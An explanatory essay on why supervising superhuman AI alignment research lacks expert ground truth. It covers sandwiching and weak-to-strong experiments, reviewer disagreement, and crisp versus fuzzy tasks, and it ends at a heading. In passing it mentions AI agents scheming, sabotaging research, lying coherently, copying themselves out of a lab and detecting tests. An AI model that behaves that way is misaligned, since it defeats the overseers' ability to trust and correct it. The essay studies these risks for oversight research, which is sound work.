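# Missing expert ground truth when supervising superhuman alignment research

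## Supervising AI that does research: the basic terms

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to find out whether they do. The companies that build the most capable systems want those systems to take over much of this research, and have started to let them. Human alignment researchers are the obvious people to judge the resulting research, but by that point they may be worse at the work than the system they are judging. Researchers have tried for some years to learn how less able people can supervise a more able machine. Their standard experiments rely on a separate group of experts who know the right answers and can tell at the end whether the supervision worked. No such experts would exist for alignment research beyond human skill.

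### Training on human judgements

A language model begins as a program that predicts text. To turn it into an assistant, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI study by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, describes this training as reinforcing behaviour that human raters score highly and penalising behaviour that they score badly. In practice, the raters usually compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The language model then produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

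This process increases predicted approval. As long as raters can tell good answers from bad ones, approval and quality rise together. When they can't, the harm depends on the kind of mistake they make. Random guesses on hard questions add noise, which averages out with more data. But if raters consistently prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, they train the model to be confidently wrong, and more data makes the problem worse. Burns and colleagues similarly note that errors in a weak model's labels depend on the example, which makes them much harder to correct for than errors scattered evenly.

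To find out which kind of mistake the raters are making, researchers need *ground truth*, a set of answers accepted as correct that they can use to score a judgement or a model's output. For a chess puzzle, this is the known solution. For a medical question, it may be an answer on which physicians agree. Physicians can agree and still be wrong, but an experiment has to treat some set of answers as correct. Developers can use ground truth to train a model or to test one. A method of supervision may not need ground truth for training but still need it for testing, because somebody has to check that the method works.

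A model that outperforms people is hard to supervise when human judgement is the only signal available and can no longer reliably assess the model's work. Go programs have beaten the best human players for years, but they avoid this problem because the rules determine who won, so nobody had to recognise their good moves to train them. By contrast, Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

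Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence (AI vastly smarter than people), made the same point in a 2023 podcast interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He said RLHF will not scale because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing. He also worried that if an AI system does as much alignment research as millions of people would, nobody can look at all of it, and reviewers will miss important bugs.

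AI can produce more research than experts have time to review, or research too difficult for them to judge, and these are separate problems. In the first case, each piece is still within some expert's reach, so a laboratory can hire more reviewers or check a sample. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think volume alone could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts cannot understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he can "barely look at raw code anymore", though he was describing a habit, and a loss of will as much as of ability. Difficulty is worse in one respect, because extra reviewers do not help if none of them can judge the work.

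### Scalable oversight and how researchers test it

The general name for the problem is *scalable oversight*. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the ability to supply reliable supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays effective once models pass broadly human-level performance. Leike defines it more narrowly and practically as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. The person or model that supervises a more capable model is the *overseer*.

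In one such technique, debate, a model argues both for and against a proposed answer and a human judge decides. Another trains an assistant model to write critiques that point the human to possible faults. A third breaks a task that is too large to judge into parts that a person can manage. All three assume that an overseer with help can judge what they could not judge alone. This assumption remains unproven in the public record, where Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading laboratory using these protocols in production.

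The bet is hard to test directly, because nobody could mark the overseer's work if the model outperformed every expert. *Sandwiching*, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, instead uses a model that is better at the task than some people and worse than others. Her example, as Bowman and colleagues retell it, is health advice from the language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also plenty of outdated or debunked research and uninformed talk from social media. People without medical training try to get it to give only appropriate advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. They might ask the same thing in many different ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. Once they are satisfied, clinicians evaluate the result. The clinicians are the *expert tier*,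 the people in the experiment who can judge the task better than both the model and its overseers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software that a model writes for users who cannot check the product themselves, and measures the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve as supervisors.

In the *weak-to-strong experiment* of Burns and colleagues, a small model stands in for the human overseer and a large model stands in for the superhuman AI. The researchers first train the small model on true labels for some task, which makes it a passable but fallible judge, and have it label new examples. They then train the large model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on true labels to see how well it can do with perfect supervision.

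A large model trained by a weaker teacher could learn to copy the teacher's errors, since it is trained to match the teacher's labels. But the large model has already learned a good deal from its original training on text, and Burns and colleagues reasoned that the weak labels might be enough to point it to a task it can already do. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether code follows the user's instructions. On this view, the overseer needs to draw out the ability, which is easier than teaching it.

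The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (weakly supervised strong model − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the strong model trained on its labels gets 75%, and the strong model trained on true labels gets 80%. Weak supervision has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. PGR is 1 if the strong model does as well as it would with true labels, 0 if it only matches its supervisor, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same three training steps and formula.

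Because PGR is a share of a gap, it does not show the level of performance. The strong model in the example has a PGR of 0.75 and still gets a quarter of the questions wrong. PGR is also sensitive to small changes in score when the gap is small. If true labels had brought the strong model only to 62%, a change of one percentage point in the weakly supervised model's score would move PGR by 0.5. All three quantities in the formula are scores against true labels, so without an answer key the experimenters could still train the large model on the small one's labels, but they could not measure how well the training had worked.

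### What alignment research produces, and why laboratories want AI to do it

Alignment research has more varied products than solving chess puzzles or exam questions, which come with answer keys. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, for example to learn which training methods raise a model's score on an alignment benchmark. Conceptual research means trying to work out what alignment should mean, how to reach it and how to measure it, and it mostly produces arguments. Direct work means making a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data.

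Cotton-Barratt classifies test design as conceptual research, although the people who run experiments often design the tests too. The classification matters for automation because an AI agent can run experiments to raise a score once someone has chosen it, but deciding whether the score measures the right thing is a different task. He expects conceptual research to be harder to automate than experimental research because it lacks a verifiable signal of progress.

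All of this work eventually contributes to an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely a model is to be safe given all the evidence. A company needs this estimate to decide whether to release a model or let it run unattended, and an error in the underlying research can make the estimate wrong.

OpenAI gave the best-known statement of the plan to automate alignment research in 2023, when it committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligence within four years. Leike told Filan that the team would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and make sure it was aligned well enough to trust. That system would then work out how to align a more capable successor, which would do the same for the next, until a later generation could align superintelligence.

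The main attraction of automating alignment research is scale. Hiring good researchers is slow, but a laboratory can add AI researchers by buying more chips. Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, so that the people doing the rest would oversee many times the present output. He expected AI to become good at running machine-learning experiments whatever alignment researchers did, because everyone who builds AI wants that. But the work specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve oversight, might lag behind unless somebody worked on automating it. He also mentioned that experts disagree a lot about which research directions are most promising. That disagreement makes it harder to use their judgments as ground truth.

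Filan raised an objection to the plan that has persisted since. An AI able to solve alignment would have to be creative, good at planning and very good at thinking about misalignment, so one would want it to be aligned beforehand. Leike called this an empirical question. He said the system could take on small, self-contained tasks with no long-term goals of its own, and developers could measure whether it was becoming good at dangerous things, such as lying coherently or copying itself out of the laboratory. This is a reasonable reply about danger, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know that the research was right. Leike suggested that trainers need not wait for a project to finish, because a person could look at a proposed direction and judge whether it seems better than any they would have thought of. This still relies on human feedback, even though the human's ability to judge the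 work is in doubt.

AI research as a whole has moved well toward automation. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved. The Chinese outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the share was under 1% in February, that no measured part of the work ran fully autonomously, and that Claude itself did the grading. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR put the company's progress at about twice its earlier pace, though Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, relays METR's finding that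 automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted.

AI systems now do some alignment research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project, published in April 2026, in which Claude agents worked on the weak-to-strong problem and designed every experiment. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and they could score the results because the correct answers already existed. The same document identifies judgement as the remaining human advantage, including judgement about which results to trust. Overseers need that skill, and Anthropic allows that AI systems may fail at it for a time and then become good at it, as they have with other skills.

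Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there will be no ground truth labels for tasks that superhuman models solve and people cannot evaluate, though they allowed themselves such labels for scientific purposes. If showing that supervision works depends on expert answers, it is unclear how to show it when no expert can provide them.

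## What the experts' answers do in a sandwiching experiment

In a sandwiching experiment, researchers bring in the experts' answers after the overseers have finished. The researchers use these answers for more than grading, and each use fails differently when the answers are missing.

### The protocol

A sandwiching experiment involves a model, non-experts who supervise it and experts who judge the result, as in Cotra's health-advice example. Bowman and colleagues call the model misaligned in the narrow sense that it performs poorly when simply asked, even though a modest intervention, such as further training on some good examples, would make it perform well.

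A sandwiching experiment has two loops. In the *inner loop*, the non-experts try to align the model. They may question it, train it on their own judgements or set up a debate, and they keep revising until they are convinced that it does the task well. The experts take part only after this, when they review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the *outer loop*, the researchers use this comparison to improve the oversight technique, and the non-experts start again. The outer loop ends with a verdict on whether the technique is sufficient for the task and, if it isn't, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

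Bowman and colleagues ultimately want to do without the outer loop. They are looking for techniques that let overseers get the inner loop right on the first attempt, without expert feedback, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

Expert data therefore has to stay out of the inner loop. The alignment researcher John Wentworth stressed this in a comment on Cotra's 2021 proposal and predicted that many readers would miss it. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasised it more. Suppose people who can't program are trying to get good code out of a model, and someone adds a few hundred solutions graded by professional engineers. The code would probably improve, but the engineers' grades might be the whole reason, and nobody could supply such grades for a task beyond every engineer. The experiment would have tested ordinary training on expert labels. Wentworth thought the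 problem was hard without expert data in the inner loop, and gave 80% odds that nobody could solve it in a way that works across domains without major conceptual progress.

In practice, the rule does not keep out all expert knowledge. A language model has already read a lot of expert writing before the experiment starts, and the protocol permits this because the non-experts are trying to draw out the model's knowledge. Some expert knowledge also enters the technique's design through the outer loop, each time researchers revise the technique in response to the experts' scores. A technique revised twenty times on medical questions may work only on medical questions, which is a reason to test it on other subjects before trusting it.

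### Five jobs

A sandwiching experiment is informative only if the task lies between the two levels of human skill, and researchers need expert answers to show that it does. If the non-experts can already do the task, their success isn't evidence about oversight, and if the experts are no better than the model, their judgments of it are of little use. A task can also become unsuitable as models improve. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gathered 1,886 test items from nine sources but left one source, a set of factual questions, out of their main experiments because the model already got 98.3% of it right.

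The most familiar use of the experts' answers is to measure how often the overseers end up with the right answer. Researchers also use them to check the overseers' confidence. An overseer who is right 75% of the time can set aside the shaky answers only if they know which ones those are. Confidence is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers a person gives with 80% confidence are correct. Non-experts in a sandwiching experiment should finish with justified confidence, and researchers need the experts' answers to see whether it is justified.

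Expert answers also let researchers choose between methods. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a common metric for this, the agent score difference, which measures how much a method favours telling the truth over deceiving. To calculate it, an experimenter has to know which statements were true.

Finally, researchers use the experts' answers to decide whether a method is good enough to use. They have to set a standard and check whether the method meets it, because even the method that ranks best may be too unreliable.

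### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a small trial to show that present-day tasks and models could fit this design. They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU draws largely on practice exams at school, university and professional level, including law and medicine. QuALITY tests understanding of short stories that run to about 5,000 words and take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant parts of the story.

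The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), trained on human feedback to be helpful. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and a separate 100 without the assistant or any other resource, and gave a confidence level for each answer. They could question the assistant however they liked and could reset it, which helped when it kept repeating an earlier mistake.

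| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted people, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Unassisted people, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, simply asked | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best condition | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Assisted people, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Assisted people, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best model condition, the assistant wrote out its reasoning twenty times and answered from the attempt that a model of human preferences rated highest. The weighted vote combined a group's answers and gave more weight to the confident ones. On both tasks, people with the assistant beat the best model condition by about ten percentage points and unassisted people by more, but they still fell well short of the expert estimates.

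The averages cover only eight of the ten participants. The other two, one in each group, did far better than the rest without any help, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, and also beat the model. Bowman and colleagues thought these two were probably just very good at trivia and speed-reading, though they couldn't fully rule out cheating. They removed both because a sandwiching experiment needs overseers who lack something the model can supply. They acknowledged that removing strong participants makes it harder to notice when assistance doesn't help.

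The trial relaxed Cotra's design in two ways. First, participants could talk to the model but could not train it or look inside it. Bowman and colleagues argue that success under this restriction is nearly as good as success without it, because one could later train the model on the answers the human-model team produces. Second, and more important here, the trial used a stored answer key instead of experts. The 90% for MMLU is an estimate by the benchmark's creators of what a committee of experts would score, and the 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people who read without the time limit. Nobody measured how well this assistant could have done under expert supervision, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap was due to the overseers. An answer key also limits the experiment to questions for which a key can be written.

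In a further departure, participants saw the correct answer after each question so that they could tell which of their strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues concede that this removed one of the main difficulties of scalable oversight, which is recognising for oneself when a method is reliable enough to use. The effect on scores looks small, since accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Still, participants were seeing the correct answers as they formed the views in their notes, which include advice to trust the assistant on facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

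### Deleting the labels

Suppose the researchers lost the MMLU answer key after the last participant finished. They would still have every conversation, chosen answer and confidence rating. They would see that average confidence rose from 54% without the assistant to 80% with it, and they could easily take this as a success.

Because the researchers have the answer key, they know that participants' accuracy rose 18 points with help, from 57% to 75%, while their confidence rose 26 points. Participants went from slightly underconfident on their own to slightly overconfident with help. The group's overconfidence was worse. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. The group therefore held about 16 of its roughly 22 wrong answers with near certainty. Keeping only the most confident answers would have raised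 accuracy from 78% to 81% and discarded more right answers than wrong ones.

The voting rule helps explain this. It multiplies the probabilities that the participants give to each option, which treats their views as independent. If four people choose the same answer at only 60% confidence, its combined probability is above 99% once the products are rescaled to sum to one. But the participants had all consulted the same assistant, and if it misled them in the same way, their agreement added little evidence.

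On QuALITY, participants' confidence rose even more, from 38% to 75%, but it ended up close to their accuracy with the assistant, which was 77%. They had been underconfident without the assistant, when their accuracy was 49%. Without the answer keys, the researchers would have seen confidence rise on both tasks but could not have told that it was well founded on the stories and somewhat excessive on the exams.

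Without the answer key, the researchers would still have had some evidence that the task was in the right range, since they could reasonably assume that people who never studied law do worse on a law exam than lawyers. But they would not have found the two participants who outperformed the model, and both would have stayed in the data as non-experts. They also could not have shown that the model was worse than experts, the half of the comparison that no longer holds once a model passes human skill.

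Without the experts' answers, researchers could no longer score how often assisted people are right. When two of them choose different answers, at least one is wrong, so disagreements would still give a minimum number of errors, but not a maximum. People could still rate their confidence, but nobody could check those ratings.

The researchers could still compare methods by the effort they take, such as the number of turns in a conversation, which averaged 10.9 on MMLU. They might also prefer the method that left people most confident, which would be a bad way to choose. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people different kinds of AI help with fact-checking. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Without known answers, researchers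 would see over-reliance only as agreement between the person and the AI.

Researchers need the experts' answers to decide whether a method is good enough. Bowman and colleagues concluded that their own method was too weak for high-stakes use, partly because participants sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence, and the researchers needed the experts' answers to find those errors. Without expert answers for a task, a laboratory would have to judge a method by its results on other tasks and argue that those results carry over, as Cotra expects them to.

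The inner loop would have run the same way without the experts' answers. People could still have questioned the assistant, settled on answers and used them to train the next model. A company can run the same loop on superhuman research, but the process would feel much the same to the people involved whether or not it was working.

### What newer experiments have added

The confidence problem persists with assistants newer than the 2022 one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a planted defect. Some of these defects were silent, meaning they passed all the automatic checks that participants could run. Participants failed to fix a silent defect in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Even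 the seven advanced programmers caught only 57% of the silent defects. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They caught more defects in the second round, but their confidence was no better calibrated.

Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that indicated trouble better than confidence did. People spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they found the defect, and rated their checking as more thorough. Researchers could record an overseer's time on any task, including one with no known answer. However, Dissanayake and colleagues needed planted defects to learn that time was informative, and it might mean something else in research that nobody fully understands.

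Looking things up doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Debate has done better, at least with human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested several forms of it on 507 people, using two-answer questions about unfamiliar science and technology. They balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3%, which is below chance, to 57.6% after the judges read a debate between two copies of a strong model. Consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, produced no improvement. *AI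 Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that debate did better than consultancy, in its case for claims about COVID-19.

In these debates, the judges' confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Among judges who had read a debate on the question they were answering, 61.3% of judgements were correct. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total. A laboratory might accept a 25% error rate for some purposes, but it would first have to know the rate.

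Xu and colleagues looked more closely at where the benefit of assistance comes from. They recruited more than 420 people and concentrated the help on questions where the model was least sure of its answer. Seeing the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%. Most of the gain came on questions the model already got right. Where it was wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The assisted people barely beat the model, whereas assisted people in 2022 had beaten it by ten points. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but an overseer who mainly learns to agree with a good model provides little oversight. In a second method, the model split each question into parts and people answered the parts it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on QuALITY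 but did not raise it on three tests of detecting deception, the tested skill closest to alignment work.

An overseer may also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed expert answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. These are long solutions with annotations that locate or describe the errors, so researchers can check whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has found the actual flaw. One set consists of arguments that correctly classify a program as right or wrong but misidentify what is wrong in it. Recchia and colleagues reason that judges may reach correct verdicts through shortcuts that stop working on harder problems. If so, an answer key alone provides too little evidence for trusting an overseer on superhuman research, and the annotations that would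 improve on it take even more expert labour.

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with a definite answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* comes closer to open-ended work, since the task is to write a requirements document for a website, which has no single correct wording. The model breaks the task into small decisions and asks a user to choose between options, and the user can also reply that they don't care or don't know. In 37 test cases with GPT-5, the documents met 67% of the requirements on average, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation.

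That experiment used a checklist as its expert tier. The researchers had language models write a full requirements document for each of a set of real websites, treated it as what the user wanted, and split it into separate requirements. This fixed the answer in advance, although the task was open-ended for the participants. Another model then judged which of these requirements the new document satisfied. Models also played most of the users, with access to the target document, and one real non-expert worked through ten cases.

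The same study trained the model that asks the questions. At first, the researchers used no expert signal and rewarded the model only for drawing fewer "don't care" replies, and the average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536. When they added rewards based on the target document, it reached 0.559. The first gain is modest but encouraging for supervision without experts, though the researchers needed the checklist to discover it.

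AI research has also had something like an expert tier. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), scientists graded agents' papers on questions from the scientists' own unpublished work, though no non-experts supervised the agents. A checklist would be harder to write for alignment research than for a website. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether a new model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. Most oversight methods assume that a person can judge each small part of a problem clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about a part like this one.

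## Three things missing when AI research passes human skill

"Lack of ground truth" can refer to three different problems: experts disagree about the relevance of an experiment, no expert understands the work better than the model does, or it takes years to find out who was right. Any one of these can occur without the others. For example, experts who disagree about an experiment's relevance may all fully understand it.

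The best Go programs lack only a stronger player to judge them, since the rules settle who won. A forecast of a company's share price a year from now also has a definite right answer, but nobody can check it until then. An alignment paper written by people has reviewers who know the subject as well as its authors do and can read it this week, but there is no agreed list of correct verdicts on papers to compare theirs with.

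A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. The forecast can be checked after a year, but the reviewers may still disagree about the paper by then. A stronger Go player could judge the program's moves, but even the most skilled analyst can't check next year's price today. Most sandwiching experiments have had experts better than the model, questions with one correct answer, and answers that could be scored soon afterwards. Overseers of an AI system doing alignment research beyond human skill could lack all three.

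### When the experts' answers are wrong

Physicists recently tested a model that was roughly as skilled as the people grading it. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from specialists in different areas of theoretical physics. They estimate that a world expert without AI would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set.

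They wanted answers that a computer could mark, but the same physics formula can be written in many equivalent forms and with different notation. They therefore gave the AI agents values for the physical quantities and asked for numbers, which would be very hard to guess. One question originally asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The final version specified the axion's speed, the solid's refractive index and several other values, and asked for the rate at two axion masses.

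The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access, solved 49 of the 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

The answer key was wrong in several places, and the model under test led the researchers to the errors. They could discover this because each question had one correct answer. If the agent and the specialist give different numbers, at least one of them has made a mistake, and the specialist can go back through the calculation to look for it. Finding a slip in one's own work after someone else has reached a different result is much easier than solving the problem from scratch, and it doesn't require the specialist to be better than the agent. Once the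 specialist has fixed the slip, agreement on a number that nobody could guess is strong evidence for both calculations. (A proof that a computer checks line by line needs even less from the human expert.)

Answers are rechecked only when the specialist and the agent disagree, so if both make the same mistake, the agent's answer is marked correct. The question also has to be precise enough for a disagreement to indicate an error. In two problems, the wording left some conventions unspecified, so more than one number was defensible and Chandra and colleagues had to widen the marking key. The one problem that Astra failed, which no other agent solved either, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. It was hard to convert into a numerical question, and the intended solution involved some play on the terms in the prompt.

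Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, chosen a good question to ask of it, and turned that question into something one can calculate. Their impression from experience, which they say they cannot quantify, is that agents proposing new problems dwell on details that people would find uninteresting. If a physicist and an agent disagree about whether a problem is interesting, they cannot settle it by checking the algebra.

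### When able reviewers disagree

Machine-learning researchers have measured how much able reviewers disagree about finished work. At NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, volunteer reviewers decide which papers to accept. In 2014 the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale as organisers in 2021, and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The 2021 committees did not know that anyone else was judging the same papers.

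| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The 23% disagreement rate makes the reviews look more consistent than they were, because the conference rejects most papers and two committees would agree on many rejections even if they chose at random. In 2021, one set of committees accepted 206 papers, the other accepted 195, and only 99 papers were on both lists. About half of the accepted papers would therefore have changed if the conference had run its review again. Random decisions would have changed about 77% of them, so the reviewers were responding to something real in the papers.

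The committees agreed least about the best work. One picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Discussion among the reviewers barely changed the correlation between the two committees' average scores, which was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so one panel's unanimity did not guarantee that another panel would agree.

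Some of these disagreements were mild, because many papers were borderline. The disagreement rate drops to 16% if near misses count as agreement. Reviewers also judge novelty and importance, and they might have agreed more often if they had only been asked whether the results were correct. The organisers judged that four papers accepted by one committee had a fatal flaw, and rejected them. For two other papers, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

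More skilled reviewers might not have helped much. In a survey of people who submitted papers that year, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better roughly a third of the time, even though they presumably understood the papers better than any reviewer. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to measure a paper's merit objectively.

A conference can estimate this kind of noise and reduce it by adding reviewers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates it for another machine-learning conference, ICLR, using reviews from 2017 to 2025, and compares its simulated disagreement rates with the results of the two NeurIPS experiments. But neither repeating reviews nor estimating noise can reveal a mistake that nearly all reviewers make, because two committees that share a mistaken belief will agree and so appear reliable.

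### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

The most developed argument that alignment research suffers from shared mistakes is *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They use Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A *crisp task* has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof or code that has to run an experiment. A *fuzzy task* has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it, for example about what a research paper implies.

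Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can say exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses very well, so a developer can safely train a model on their judgements. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Collecting more judgements on these tasks only reinforces the error, as it does when raters consistently prefer confident wrong answers. The NeurIPS experiments show that research evaluation is fuzzy, but they can't show that it is hard to supervise in this sense, because that would require an independent way of knowing which papers were good.

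The same project can contain both kinds of task. Checking whether a model misbehaved can seem crisp, but an agent that searches for ways to make it misbehave also has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, and how to interpret an ambiguous response. Bowkis and colleagues think that work that looks easy to check will involve many small judgements like these, and that they will affect the answers to larger questions, such as whether the experiment was valid.

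Alignment research has more of this than research on making models more capable. A team that wants a model to write better code can train it, measure how well it writes code, then adjust the training and measure again. A team that wants to know whether a model would do something disastrous if it had the chance can't safely give it that chance. It has to measure an *alignment proxy*, which stands in for the alignment of a deployed model. The proxy could be an honesty test, a signal inside the neural network, or an experiment on a weaker model that researchers have deliberately misaligned. Someone then has to judge what the result implies about the model the company wants to release.

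Companies rely on several such proxies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) groups its methods into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which someone tries to bring out bad behaviour. It also discusses whether test results carry over to real use, and whether models can tell they are being tested. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

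The overall safety assessment includes all the judgements about proxies. Bowkis and colleagues assume a plan like OpenAI's, in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. The assessment estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that agent will do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge its research well enough for the following round. An overconfident assessment could therefore leave an unreliable agent producing the evidence about its own successor.

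Their argument concerns agents that are not plotting anything but produce convincing research with serious mistakes. They deliberately leave out two other ways the plan could fail. An agent might sabotage the research, or the researchers might find no way to align the next agent and know that they had failed.

### Why iteration may come too late

Scientists have often shared a mistaken belief and eventually given it up. Bowkis and colleagues use the example of the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Most physicists accepted it on poor evidence, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to abandon it. Physics progressed despite bad individual judgements because physicists could test ideas, build on the ones that seemed to work, and discover their mistakes. This process works less well in psychology,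 where hypotheses are harder to test.

If a company wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe and lets it act freely, the first clear evidence of the mistake could be a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that alignment researchers cannot rely on trial and error, and that agents must perform well on hard-to-supervise tasks the first time.

One reader disputed a related argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by Anthropic alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The reader replied that alignment is much easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and still be all right. They can learn from a chatbot that starts praising Hitler, just as engineers learn from a bridge that falls down. The reader also thought no new model would suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need so much capital and progress has been so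 smooth. Hubinger agreed that current models are quite well aligned, but he expects the problem to become substantially harder. The discussion then turned to whether the gap in ability between one model and the next is growing, which depends on how one measures ability.

Recent events give the optimistic view some support. Cotra mentions a wave of misalignment incidents in 2026, after which both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Developers got feedback from deployed or nearly deployed systems and acted on it. But they could only respond to failures that somebody noticed and that did limited damage. The argument made by Bowkis and colleagues also depends on some important errors staying hidden until a model is capable enough to do irreversible harm. No experiment has settled whether this is true.

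### Why AI's errors may be harder to spot

Human alignment researchers make mistakes too, and their colleagues miss some of them. Bowkis et al. give five reasons why reviewers would miss more mistakes in research by AI agents.

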